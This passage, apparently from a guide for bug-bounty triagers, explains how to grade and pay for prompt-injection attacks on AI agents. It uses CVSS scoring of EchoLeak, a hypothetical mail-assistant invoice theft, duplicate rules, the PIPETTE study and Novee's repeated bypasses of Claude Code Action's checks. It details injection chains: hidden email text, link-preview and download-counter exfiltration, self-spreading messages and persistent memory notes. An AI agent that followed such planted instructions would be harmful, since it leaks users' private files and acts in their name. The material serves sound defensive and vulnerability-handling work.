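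| Low | The agent makes a small change that the victim can easily undo, such as relabelling an email or saving a note to memory |

The grader then makes up to three adjustments, without going above Critical or below Low.

The severity level should drop by one if the victim has to do something beyond normal use, such as clicking a link that the attack produced, and by two if they also have to ignore a clear warning. Asking a mail assistant to summarise the inbox is normal use, so it doesn't lower the level.

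**Reach.** The severity level rises by one if a single planted injection can affect several users, for example through a shared document. Sending the same email to a thousand people doesn't count, because an attacker can repeat almost any attack that way.

**Persistence** raises the level by one. An attack is persistent if it leaves something in the product that keeps working after the session ends and that the victim is unlikely to notice. A stolen file doesn't qualify, because the starting level already reflects that the victim can't get it back.

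SearchLeak would be High on this scale, because it starts at Critical and drops one level for needing a click. An owner who believes that people click links to the company's own website without thinking could defensibly leave out the reduction for those links, if the policy said so in advance.

The success rate in the reproduction trials should not normally affect the severity level, because an attacker can usually try again. The triager can write the rate beside the level, as in "Critical, 12 of 20", and use it to decide which of two reports at the same level to handle first. If the attacker gets only one attempt, a success rate of a few per cent is a good reason to lower the level by one.

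The scale's main weakness is that its steps are arbitrary. The level could drop by one whether the number of likely victims falls by half or by 99%, and the owner will rarely know which is closer to the truth. Graders will also disagree about words such as "serious" and "minor". HackerOne advises owners to define their levels with concrete examples, which helps graders agree but does not make the steps less arbitrary.

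### Five versions of the mail assistant flaw

Suppose researchers report five attacks on the mail assistant, each beginning with hidden text in an incoming email. The table compares the grades for these attacks. Neither HackerOne nor Bugcrowd has graded these exact cases, so their columns give the closest match.

| Variant | Microsoft | HackerOne | Bugcrowd 1.17 | Four-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
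| Biased summary | No severity | Out of scope | P4 | No level |
| Leak after a click | Important | Medium | P1 | High |
| Leak without a click | Critical | Medium | P1 | Critical |
| Instruction saved to memory | No row | No clear match | No entry | Medium |
| Message that spreads to other users | Critical if sending mail is a "privileged action" | High or Critical | No entry | Critical |

In the biased summary example, hidden text makes the assistant describe the sender's quote as the best one available. Only the summary's wording changes, so the report fails the fourth question of the earlier test, which requires a concrete read, write or execution. The report should go to the team that handles content problems. HackerOne similarly gives "bias without security impact" as an example of an out-of-scope issue.

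The summary can still be harmful even if it has no severity level. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), written for the bounty platform Intigriti, points out that an agent can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure, which conventional severity scores were not designed to measure. If the hidden text made the assistant present a thief's bank details as a genuine supplier's, the user could lose a lot of money. The content team should have its own deadline for such cases.

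A prompt injection can make the assistant add a link to its summary with the text of an invoice in the link's address. When the user clicks the link, the attacker's server receives the text. The attack starts at Critical because private data reaches an outsider, and the required click lowers it to High. The triager should check whether the app automatically loads a preview of the link. If it does, the data may leave before anyone clicks, and the attack stays at Critical.

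**The leak without a click** is the original invoice theft. It starts at Critical, and no adjustment lowers it. The assistant can search all of the user's files, so HackerOne's lower grade makes less sense here than it would if the attacker could obtain only one harmless document.

**The saved instruction.** The assistant stores a note that the sender is an approved supplier. The attack starts at Low because the note is a small change that the user can delete. It rises to Medium because the note keeps influencing answers in later sessions and the user has no reason to look for it. It would stay at Low if the assistant announced each new memory and offered an undo button. If the researcher opened a new session and showed that the assistant now sent invoices to the "approved supplier" without asking, the attack would start at Critical, because the saved note would have led to a theft.

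A spreading message is a hostile email that makes the assistant send copies of it to the user's contacts. If a contact uses the same assistant, it sends further copies from that account. The attack starts at High because the assistant sends messages in the victim's name, and it rises to Critical because it can spread to other accounts, even if nobody loses any data.

A researcher needs at least three test accounts to demonstrate this. A copy sent from the first account to the second shows only that the assistant forwards the email. Another copy sent from the second account to the third shows that the hidden text survived forwarding and worked again. The owner should provide a closed test environment in which the assistant can't send mail to real addresses, because the researcher couldn't recall a copy that reached one.

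A spreading message that also stole invoices would be far more dangerous than a single theft, but both would be rated Critical because the scale has only four levels. The triager should note on the report that the message spreads, so that engineers deal with it before other Critical flaws.

### Effects that nobody has demonstrated

Researchers often stop before causing the worst effect because rules such as Anthropic's require it. Grading only what they did would penalise them for being careful, but if every plausible consequence counted, nearly every report would be Critical, since an agent that follows one injected instruction might do almost anything.

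In one of HackerOne's Medium examples, a researcher can call internal functions that should be restricted, but "no actual data or settings change occurs without additional steps". HackerOne rates the access alone as Medium and reserves the higher levels for completed harm.

For an agent, the grade should depend on what the step the researcher hasn't demonstrated requires. If that step uses a permission the attack has already reached, the company should run the test itself and count the result as demonstrated. For example, a researcher who makes the mail assistant send one planted invoice doesn't need to steal a contract as well, because the file search and the outgoing message would work the same way. An engineer can confirm this on a test account in a few minutes.

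Microsoft has a similar rule in its severity table for Windows. If a flaw combines with intended behaviour to produce a more serious class of flaw, Microsoft rates it at the more serious class. File search and outgoing mail are intended features of the assistant, so an injection that can use both should be graded on what they make possible together.

When grading severity, the company should not count a step that depends on a second flaw nobody has found. For example, a researcher might argue that the same injection could read other customers' mailboxes. That would require the mail service to fail to enforce its access checks, and nothing in the report suggests that it does. The triager can record the claim and the missing step in a separate field and leave both out of the grade.

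Some claims fall between these cases. The researcher with the saved instruction may believe it will eventually cause a theft, but the assistant might refuse to follow it. The triager should grade the report as Medium for now and ask an engineer to run the later session. Meanwhile, the owner can treat the report as Critical if that is easy to do, for instance by switching off new memories for a few days.

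A severity level also applies only to the product as it was when it was tested. If the owner later lets the mail assistant pay invoices, an unfixed flaw that could previously only save a note to memory may be able to move money, so each new tool is a reason to regrade open reports.

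## Scoring an injection with CVSS

A company that publishes an injection as a CVE usually attaches a CVSS score, and its customers use it to decide what to deal with first. Injections against agents can score very high. The CoSnitch attack on Copilot scored 8.8, the Comment and Control attack on coding agents scored 9.4, and a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI scored the maximum of 10.0.

CVSS uses a formula to calculate a score from inputs that people choose, and people can easily disagree about the inputs for a prompt injection. EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, has two official scores that differ by 1.8 points.

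FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains CVSS, defines the base score in version 3.1 as the severity of the flaw itself, assuming a reasonable worst case across everywhere the product is used. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 and above Critical. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish its vector, a short string that records each metric's value, so that others can check the result.

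### The eight base metrics

The base score has eight metrics. The table shows one defensible set of values for the mail assistant's invoice theft. These values give a score of 8.2, or High.

| Metric | Question to ask about an injection | Invoice theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where does the attacker's text enter? | Network: it arrives by email |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low, though the attack sometimes fails |
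| Privileges Required (PR) | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None: an email address is enough |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must anyone other than the attacker do something? | None: the assistant reads new mail automatically |
| Scope (S) | Does the harm reach something that a different access-control system protects? | Unchanged, though assessors could disagree |
| Confidentiality (C) | What can the attacker read? | High: any file the assistant can find |
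| Integrity (I) | What can the attacker change? | Low: the assistant sends a message the user didn't write |
| Availability (A) | Does the service stop working? | None |

Privileges Required refers to the attacker's access, not the agent's. The agent's access to a whole company's files doesn't change this metric, but it can increase the loss of confidentiality. If the attacker needed an ordinary account at the victim's company, for example to edit a shared document, the value would be Low and the score would fall from 8.2 to 7.1.

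Availability refers to the service, not the data in it. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the example of an attacker who deletes every web file in a directory, which harms only integrity because the server still runs. Likewise, an injection that made the mail assistant empty the user's mailbox would cause a serious loss of integrity but no loss of availability.

The assessor should assume that the product has whatever reasonable settings the attack needs. Connecting a file store to the mail assistant is ordinary, so the score shouldn't drop because other users haven't connected one. FIRST would not extend this assumption to a setting that the vendor explicitly tells people never to use.

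Attack Vector is easy to choose for email but can be harder for a coding agent on a laptop. Suppose the user downloads a project, and a hostile file in it makes the agent upload the user's passwords. FIRST's guide says to choose Local when one program receives the malicious data and passes it to a separate, vulnerable program. It also says to choose Network when the attack needs a network connection to collect stolen data. This attack fits both rules. With the other values unchanged from the invoice theft, Network gives 8.2 and Local gives 6.8. Network seems the better choice if the theft can't succeed without the connection.

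### EchoLeak: 9.3 or 7.5

EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public on 11 June 2025. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces a social-media post that credits the discovery to Aim Labs and summarises the attack. An attacker's email containing hidden instructions sits unread in the victim's inbox. When the victim asks Copilot a routine question, Copilot's search step retrieves the email and adds it to the model's context. The instructions can then make Copilot disclose information to the attacker.

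The CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025) lists Microsoft's base vector as network attack vector (AV:N), low attack complexity (AC:L), no privileges required (PR:N), no user interaction (UI:N), changed scope (S:C), high confidentiality loss (C:H), low integrity loss (I:L) and no availability loss (A:N).

To calculate the score, an assessor replaces each value with a number from FIRST's specification. The first step measures how easy the flaw is to exploit, using Network (0.85), Low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and no user interaction (0.85):

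$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.887$$

The second step combines the three kinds of loss. High confidentiality loss counts as 0.56, Low integrity loss as 0.22 and no availability loss as 0:

$$\text{ISS} = 1 - (1-0.56)(1-0.22)(1-0) = 0.6568$$

ISS stands for impact sub-score. Microsoft recorded a scope change, which calls for this formula:

$$\text{Impact} = 7.52\,(0.6568 - 0.029) - 3.25\,(0.6568 - 0.02)^{15} \approx 4.717$$

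Finally, the assessor adds the two results, multiplies by 1.08 because the scope changed, caps the total at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place:

$$1.08 \times (3.887 + 4.717) \approx 9.293 \;\rightarrow\; 9.3$$

If the victim's question counted as user interaction, the last factor in the first step would be 0.62 instead of 0.85. Exploitability would fall to about 2.835, and the score would be

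$$1.08 \times (2.835 + 4.717) \approx 8.157 \;\rightarrow\; 8.2$$

That one decision would move EchoLeak from Critical to High.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, lists Microsoft's score beside its own, which is 7.5. NVD's analysts agreed with Microsoft on six metrics but recorded no scope change and no loss of integrity. Without a scope change, the formula for impact is simply 6.42 times the ISS:

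$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 3.887 \approx 7.482 \;\rightarrow\; 7.5$$

Both changes contribute to the gap:

| Scope | Integrity loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None (NVD's choice) | 7.5 |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low (Microsoft's choice) | 9.3 |

The CVE record doesn't include either assessor's reasons. The public description mentions only disclosure, which better supports NVD's view of integrity, but Microsoft had investigated the flaw and may have known of a further effect. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which uses descriptive labels instead of a score, recorded the technical impact as "total" and the attack as automatable.

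People who look up EchoLeak may see only one of its two scores, NVD's 7.5 or Microsoft's 9.3. Intruder's page lists 7.5 because NVD marks its own score as primary. Microsoft's full vector also includes temporal metrics, which adjust a score for factors such as whether a fix exists. These reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.1, so a comparison between two flaws should use base scores for both.

A published vector can also help readers find a mistake in a score. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) covers another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft rated Critical. The page shows a base score of 7.5 and a vector with no integrity loss, but lists the integrity loss separately as Low. It evidently mixes two assessments, because its temporal score of 7.1 matches a Low integrity loss and a base score of 8.2, while no integrity loss would give a temporal score of 6.5.

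### Where assessors disagree

EchoLeak shows disagreement about scope and integrity. Several other choices can change an injection's score just as much. The table changes one metric at a time in the invoice theft:

| Change | New score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | High |
| User interaction becomes Required | 7.1 | High |
| Attack complexity becomes High | 6.5 | Medium |
| Scope becomes Changed | 9.3 | Critical |

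**User interaction.** FIRST asks whether the attacker can succeed alone or needs another user, or a process that user starts, to take part. Read literally, this means that if the assistant reads the hostile email only when the user asks for a summary, the request counts as user interaction. Yet Microsoft and NVD both recorded None for EchoLeak, which reportedly needed the victim to ask a question.

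Their choice makes sense if the metric is meant to measure how much an attacker depends on luck or persuasion, because people use an assistant to ask it things. If the attacker needs the victim to open a particular document, Required is the natural value. The problem doesn't arise for the mail assistant, because it processes each email on arrival. If it did so on phones but waited for a request on desktop computers, FIRST would allow a separate score for each version, but an owner who published only one score would have to use the higher one.

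**Attack complexity.** The invoice theft worked in 12 of 20 trials. FIRST describes a Low-complexity attack as one with "repeatable success" and a High-complexity attack as one that depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. An assessor could reasonably count the randomness in the model's output as such a condition.

But FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses and default defences, so the hours a researcher spends finding wording that works don't make the attack complex. Retrying also takes little effort, so Low is the better value for Attack Complexity here. High would be reasonable if the attacker had only one chance, or had to wait for a rare event such as an administrator's annual audit.

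CVSS version 3.1 accounts for unreliable attacks in one of its temporal metrics, Exploit Code Maturity, which distinguishes code that works in most situations from a proof of concept that may need substantial changes. An assessor can therefore record an attack's practical limits without altering the base score.

**Scope.** FIRST says that scope changes when a flaw in one component affects resources that a different "security authority" controls. A security authority is a mechanism that controls access, such as an operating system or a sandbox. The mail assistant and the file store belong to different companies and have separate access controls, which suggests a scope change.

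FIRST's examples mostly suggest the opposite. An attack on a web application's database usually leaves scope unchanged if the application and the database share credentials. The guide also describes an application that gives users restricted access to resources it shares with other systems. An attacker who abuses that access does not change scope, because a valid path across the boundary already existed. The user deliberately gave the mail assistant such a path to the file store, which returned a file the user was allowed to read.

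FIRST's clearer examples of a scope change include an escape from a virtual machine to its host and a web application flaw that affects the victim's browser. An injection that breaks out of an agent's sandbox, or runs code in the user's browser, would therefore qualify. A sensible rule is to choose Unchanged if the agent used a connection as the user had set it up, and Changed if the attack reached something the agent had no permitted route to. This rule doesn't settle every case, because FIRST's formal definition still supports Changed whenever two companies' access controls are involved.

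An assessor could score only the first effect of the hidden text, the change in the model's output, or the whole chain of effects. The invoice theft scores 5.3 if the assessor counts only that first effect, as a Low loss of integrity. Counting the stolen file as well raises the score to 8.2.

FIRST tells assessors to score the final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one of its examples, a web server reveals its administrator's password to a remote attacker. The assessor counts only the loss of confidentiality, because nothing shows that the attacker can reach a place to log in. Similarly, a mail assistant that leaks an API key causes a High loss of confidentiality, but the assessor should not add a loss of integrity until someone shows that an attacker could use the key to change something.

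When an attack combines several vulnerabilities, the assessor should follow FIRST's guidance on chains by listing each flaw with its score and then scoring the combination. The guide's example is a remote flaw that needs user interaction, combined with a local flaw that does more damage. By the CVSS formula, they score 6.3 and 7.8 separately and 8.8 together.

The guide's instruction to use the "least-restrictive" exploitability metrics can mislead. An assessor who applied it to each metric separately would drop the required user interaction and get a score of 9.8, but the guide's own vector keeps that requirement. An injection that first hijacks an assistant and then needs the victim to click a link should keep User Interaction as Required, even though the first stage works without a click.

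The invoice theft doesn't need a separate chain score, because it combines one vulnerability with the assistant's ordinary features.

### How often assessors agree

NIST has compared its analysts' choices of CVSS metric values with those of companies that assign CVEs. Of three comparisons, the one with HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, showed the most agreement. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) found that the two agreed on 237 of 256 metric values, or 92.6%. In one case, HiddenLayer thought the attacker needed low privileges, while NIST's analyst thought the attacker needed none.

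Agreement was lower elsewhere. It was 77.5% of 320 values in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 01/23/2026* (2026), which covered a company that reports many flaws, and 59.7% of 216 values in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for F-Secure as of 04/26/2022* (2022). For one F-Secure flaw, the company recorded user interaction as Required, while NIST's analyst recorded it as None. The same decision would move EchoLeak between Critical and High.

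These figures measure agreement on individual metrics, and scores can differ widely even when that agreement is high. Microsoft and NVD agreed on 75% of EchoLeak's metrics, but their scores differed by 1.8 points. If agreement on each metric were independent, a rate of 92.6% would produce identical vectors only about 54% of the time. The true share is probably higher, since disagreements tend to cluster in difficult cases.

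The comparisons don't isolate prompt injections, so they can't show whether assessors agree less about injections than about other flaws. They do show that assessors often disagree about ordinary software, where the metrics have been used for years. In a better test, several assessors would independently score the same injection reports.

The formula adds some uncertainty. FIRST's experts sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups and then fitted the formula to those groups, accepting errors of up to half a point. FIRST says a combination its experts consider High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. EchoLeak's 9.3 is at the top of that range, so its Critical label is less certain than it looks.

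### What CVSS 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 prevents some of these arguments by splitting the disputed metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists three changes that matter for injections.

User interaction can now be None, Passive or Active. According to Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0*, Passive covers actions the user couldn't reasonably recognise as part of an attack, and Active covers actions an educated user could spot. Asking Copilot a routine question fits Passive well, so an assessor no longer has to score it either as no interaction or the same as ignoring a warning.

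A new metric, Attack Requirements, records conditions that make an attack harder but aren't deliberate defences. Debricked's example is a race condition, a timing flaw that an attacker may have to try several times to exploit. An injection that depends on random sampling in the model is similar, so an assessor could mark Attack Requirements as Present and leave Attack Complexity at Low. But FIRST designed the metric for conventional software, and assessors may still disagree about whether an attack that works 95% of the time has such a requirement.

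FIRST also retired Scope. Assessors now record losses to the vulnerable system separately from losses to any subsequent systems. For the invoice theft, they still have to decide whether the file store is part of the vulnerable system, but the vector will show which they assigned the loss to, which a Scope value of Changed or Unchanged does not.

Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which add information but do not alter the final score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. Even with these changes, CVSS does not measure how likely an attack is. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says in a section heading that the base score measures "Severity, not Risk".

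An owner starting a new programme should use version 4.0 if its tools and customers can handle it. During a transition, it can publish both the 3.1 and 4.0 vectors, but it should not compare the two scores as though they were on one scale.

### AIVSS and other AI-specific scores

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for what makes agents different. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In mid-2026, Spektion's *AI Security* still listed that as the current version and described the system as early-stage.

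AIVSS treats an agent as a "force multiplier" for an ordinary flaw. It has four inputs:

- the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score;
- an Agentic AI Risk Score, based on ten factors that can make a flaw in an agent more dangerous;
- a threat multiplier;
- a mitigation factor, which accounts for the defences in place.

To score the invoice theft, a triager would first calculate the CVSS 4.0 base score and then rate the mail assistant on the ten factors. The remaining two inputs adjust the score for the threat and for defences, such as a confirmation step before the assistant sends mail. Two owners who use the same model and receive the same hostile email could therefore get different scores if only one has that step.

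This may help a company decide which of its agents needs attention first, but it is less useful for grading a bounty report.

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so any dispute about user interaction or the boundaries of the vulnerable system also affects the AIVSS score. AIVSS may also count the same danger twice. Spektion says the final AIVSS score reflects what the agent can do and access, but an agent's access to private files already raises the CVSS score through the loss of confidentiality.

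Ratings such as low, medium and high are ordinal, which means they show order but not how far apart the levels are. A formula that adds or multiplies them treats those gaps as known. OWASP includes a caveat about this in its specification. CVSS has a similar weakness, but FIRST at least fitted its formula to expert judgements of real vulnerabilities.

OWASP scores ten core risks for agents, including tool misuse, access control violation, and goal and instruction manipulation, and acknowledges that these three often overlap or reinforce each other. The invoice theft arguably belongs to all three, so two triagers could score it differently if each borrowed the score for a different category.

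Jailbreaks may soon have their own scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the draft gives zero to three points each for capability gain, breadth of capability, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Capability gain limits the overall rating, because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools doesn't help an attacker much. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the group advises against relying on it before then.

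That scale would be a poor fit for the invoice theft. The thief gains no new hacking ability, only somebody else's file.

### A scoring procedure

A programme can use CVSS even if assessors disagree on some metrics, as long as it records how it reached the score. These steps use version 3.1, but the same approach works for 4.0.

1. **Write down the demonstrated chain.** Start with the attacker's text and end with the last effect that the researcher or the company's own engineers have reproduced. For the mail assistant, that last effect is the sent invoice.
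2. **Identify the vulnerable component.** This is the component that the owner would repair. In the invoice theft it is the assistant's harness.
3. **Choose the eight values.** If the chain combines separate vulnerabilities, score each one as well as the combination, and keep any action that the victim must take.
4. **Record each disputed metric with a reason.** Include the value that the assessor rejected and the score it would have produced. One sentence for each is usually enough.
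5. **Keep the success rate in its own field.** Don't multiply the score by the rate or change Attack Complexity merely because some trials failed.
6. **Ask the researcher to check the vector.** They may know of a condition that the assessor missed, and a specific objection to one metric is easier to resolve than a complaint that 8.2 feels too low.

CVSS 3.1 has no metrics for persistence or the ability to spread between users. FIRST allows organisations to add their own metrics, provided they put them in a separate group with a separate vector and do not change the standard formula. For most programmes, a note about these properties beside the score is enough.

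The finished record for the invoice theft might read:

The emailed injection has a CVSS 3.1 base score of 8.2 (High), with the vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:L/A:N. Scope is unchanged because the assistant used a file store that the user had connected, and the store enforced the user's permissions correctly. Changed scope would raise the score to 9.3. Attack complexity is low because the attacker can easily resend the email. High complexity would reduce the score to 6.5. The injection succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (95% interval: 39% to 78%). The programme rates its severity as Critical because an outsider obtained a private file without any action by the user.

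The last line comes from the programme's own four-level scale, which the owner should use to set deadlines and payments. The CVSS score is for customers who need to compare this flaw with others.

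## Handling duplicates and setting payments

Before paying for a graded report, the owner has to check whether someone reported the same flaw earlier, because Google and Anthropic both pay only the first person. Duplicates are harder to recognise in prompt injection than in ordinary software, where two reports of SQL injection in the same form field are plainly one bug. Two injections against the mail assistant can have no words in common and still exploit the same missing check.

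Chance can also affect who counts as first. Anthropic pays the earliest report only if its staff can fully reproduce it. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail 20 trials in a row about 12% of the time, and the bounty could then go to a later researcher whose attack happened to work in triage. It would be fairer to count the earliest report as first if either the trials or the company's logs confirm it.

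### Four ways to count three reports

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe report attacks on the mail assistant, in that order, each with differently worded hidden text:

- Ana hides instructions in the body of an email, and the assistant sends an invoice to an outside address.
- Ben hides his in a PDF attached to an email. The assistant again sends an invoice to an outside address.
- Chloe uses the body of an email, like Ana. The assistant writes a summary containing a link, with the invoice's text in the link's address. The app loads a preview of the link, so the text reaches Chloe's server without a click.

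All three attacks are Critical on the four-level scale. In this example, the owner pays $5,000 for each separate finding, the minimum HackerOne recommends for a Critical report on an AI system with some existing controls.

| Reports count as duplicates if they share | Findings paid | Total | Who earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 3 | $15,000 | Nobody |
| Entry point | 2 | $10,000 | Chloe |
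| Missing control | 2 | $10,000 | Ben |
| Final effect | 1 | $5,000 | Ben and Chloe |

Grouping by wording is the easiest rule to exploit. Anyone who learned of Ana's attack could have a language model rephrase her text a hundred times and claim $5,000 for each version that worked.

Grouping reports by entry point costs the same as grouping them by missing control, but it pays the wrong person. The owner will probably fix Ana's flaw by making the harness ask the user before it sends a file to a new address. That also stops Ben's attack, because his PDF leads to the same kind of outgoing message, but not Chloe's, which sends no message. Under the entry-point rule, the programme would pay Ben for a flaw the owner was already going to fix, but would reject Chloe's report of a second flaw.

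Treating reports with the same final effect as duplicates saves money, but once someone has reported one way to steal an invoice, nobody else has a financial reason to look for another.

The missing control is therefore the best basis for identifying duplicates, and it is close to Anthropic's rule of one bounty per underlying issue. Its weakness is that researchers usually can't see the controls, and the owner chooses the fix. If the owner stripped hidden text from email bodies instead, Ben's PDF would still work and his report would not be a duplicate.

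An owner can settle most of these cases with a test. Engineers apply the earlier report's fix to a test version of the product, and the triager reruns the later attack. If it still works, the owner pays the researcher who reported it. Paying on this basis also gives the owner a small financial reason to choose the broader fix, since a narrow one leaves more reports to pay for. One run is usually enough when the fix is a confirmation step, because the step either appears or doesn't. When the fix is a classifier or further training, the triager has to repeat the full set of trials.

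Nobody can test a report against a fix that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic expects to close many reports about the Claude Code permission prompt as duplicates because it is already building a fix. A company in that position should keep the closed reports, retest the attacks when the fix is ready and pay for those that still work.

Ben deserves some payment, because he showed that the model also reads instructions in PDFs. For AI safety issues that people can trigger in several ways, HackerOne recommends "flags", which are fixed payments for each severity level. Its example is $250 for a prompt that produces an image containing blood. The mail assistant's owner could similarly pay $250 for a new way to exploit a control already known to be missing.

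A later report can also show that a known flaw is worse than it looked. For example, one researcher might make the assistant save a false note to memory, which is rated Medium, and another might use the same missing control to steal an invoice. HackerOne's minimum for a Medium report is $750, so the owner could pay the second researcher $4,250, the difference between that minimum and a $5,000 award for the theft.

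### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Sometimes the only fix is to train the model to resist better, so there is no missing control to group reports by. The company then has to group them by technique, meaning how the injected text draws the model away from the user's task. One common technique is to claim that the task is already finished. Another is to present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

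*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that this distinction matters for defence as well as payment. The paper studied two published tools for attacking agents, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, receiving a reward whenever one works.

The researchers ran each tool for 250 training steps against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. They used 560 pairs of tasks, each combining a legitimate request with a malicious one. They then retrained the target model on all the successful injections in one of two ways. Fine-tuning taught the model to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

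They then attacked the retrained models on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark. One attack used an injection written in advance that imitated the model's chat formatting. The other two kept rewriting the injection, for up to about 250 attempts per pair. Each percentage below is the highest success rate among the three attacks, so lower is better. The last column shows results for the researchers' own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE.

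| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: successful injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| After reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B: successful injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Models trained on PISmith's larger collections were easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons, although PISmith had looked like the stronger tool on Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75% of the practice tasks there, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer.

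Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test was small. The widest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The 95% Wilson intervals for those rates, 33–63% and 16–43%, overlap, and the other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. The researchers also chose pairs on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than ordinary use. The study doesn't establish that a bigger collection makes a model weaker, but it gives good reason to doubt that the number of successful attacks is a good guide to how well a model will resist new ones.

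He and colleagues think the extra attacks were mostly repeats. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

To look past the wording, the researchers had a language model explain how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the explanations into vectors and looked for a small set of shared techniques by solving

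$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}$$

Here $X$ holds the explanations, each column of $D$ is a technique, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each technique an explanation uses. The first term penalises a poor match with the explanations. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises using many techniques at once.

Another language model then rated how well the techniques found so far explained attacks from outside the collection, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to run from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first 50 training steps. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

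PIPETTE did better after the researchers changed what the attack tool earned. Besides the usual reward for success, it received

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - \mathrm{ES})$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and $\mathrm{ES}$ is the share of the attack that known techniques explain. If known techniques explained 90% of a working attack, the tool got only a tenth of this extra reward.

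That is close to a duplicate rule for software. Bounty hunters who earn the same for every working text have a similar incentive to repeat what works, although the study tested programs, not people. He and colleagues also don't claim that repetition alone caused the gap, since the collections differed in size and sampling too. An owner shouldn't copy the formula, because the rating model would set people's pay and hasn't been checked against human judgements. But the owner can easily apply the principle by hand, paying in full for a new technique and a small fixed sum for a new wording of an old one.

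### Novee's repeated attacks on Claude Code

Deciding what counts as one underlying issue is harder when the same researcher gets past each repair. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security firm Novee, got past successive fixes to Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on GitHub, and disclosed his findings in July 2026. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he attacked Anthropic's own repository in its default configuration and that Anthropic paid him a bounty in each round.

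Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes three successive flaws. Anthropic's harness made 23 checks for command injection but treated an option for the program git as harmless text, which git then ran as a program. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, the researcher, Meged, got secrets out through read commands that the harness approved automatically. His last method used the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Presumably the agent's downloads changed the counts, which anyone can read. Meged says this left no logs and needed no connection to his own server.

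Each attack got past a different control, so the missing-control rule supports three payments. Meged, however, attributes all three attacks to a single problem. One stage of the harness marks something as safe, and a later stage relies on that result when it no longer holds. If Anthropic had accepted his diagnosis and strictly applied its rule about underlying issues, he would have earned one bounty.

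Meged told Help Net Security that paying was the right call and that Anthropic's fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. But he objects that a bounty for each bypass sends a "perverse signal", because it suggests the company considers the matter closed even though the weakness in the design remains.

He contrasts this with Google, which he says called its response to a related flaw an "Update to the Trust Model". The flaw was in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes two weaknesses. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in, including settings an attacker could have put there. In the mode that runs tools without asking, it also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands, so a prompt injection could run others. Every CVSS metric in the advisory has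 its worst value, which gives the maximum score of 10.0.

Google's change did more than block one attack. Gemini CLI now requires someone to mark a folder as trusted before it loads that folder's settings in unattended runs, and it applies the command list in both modes. Customers' automated jobs that relied on the old behaviour stopped loading their settings, and according to the advisory, some may fail silently.

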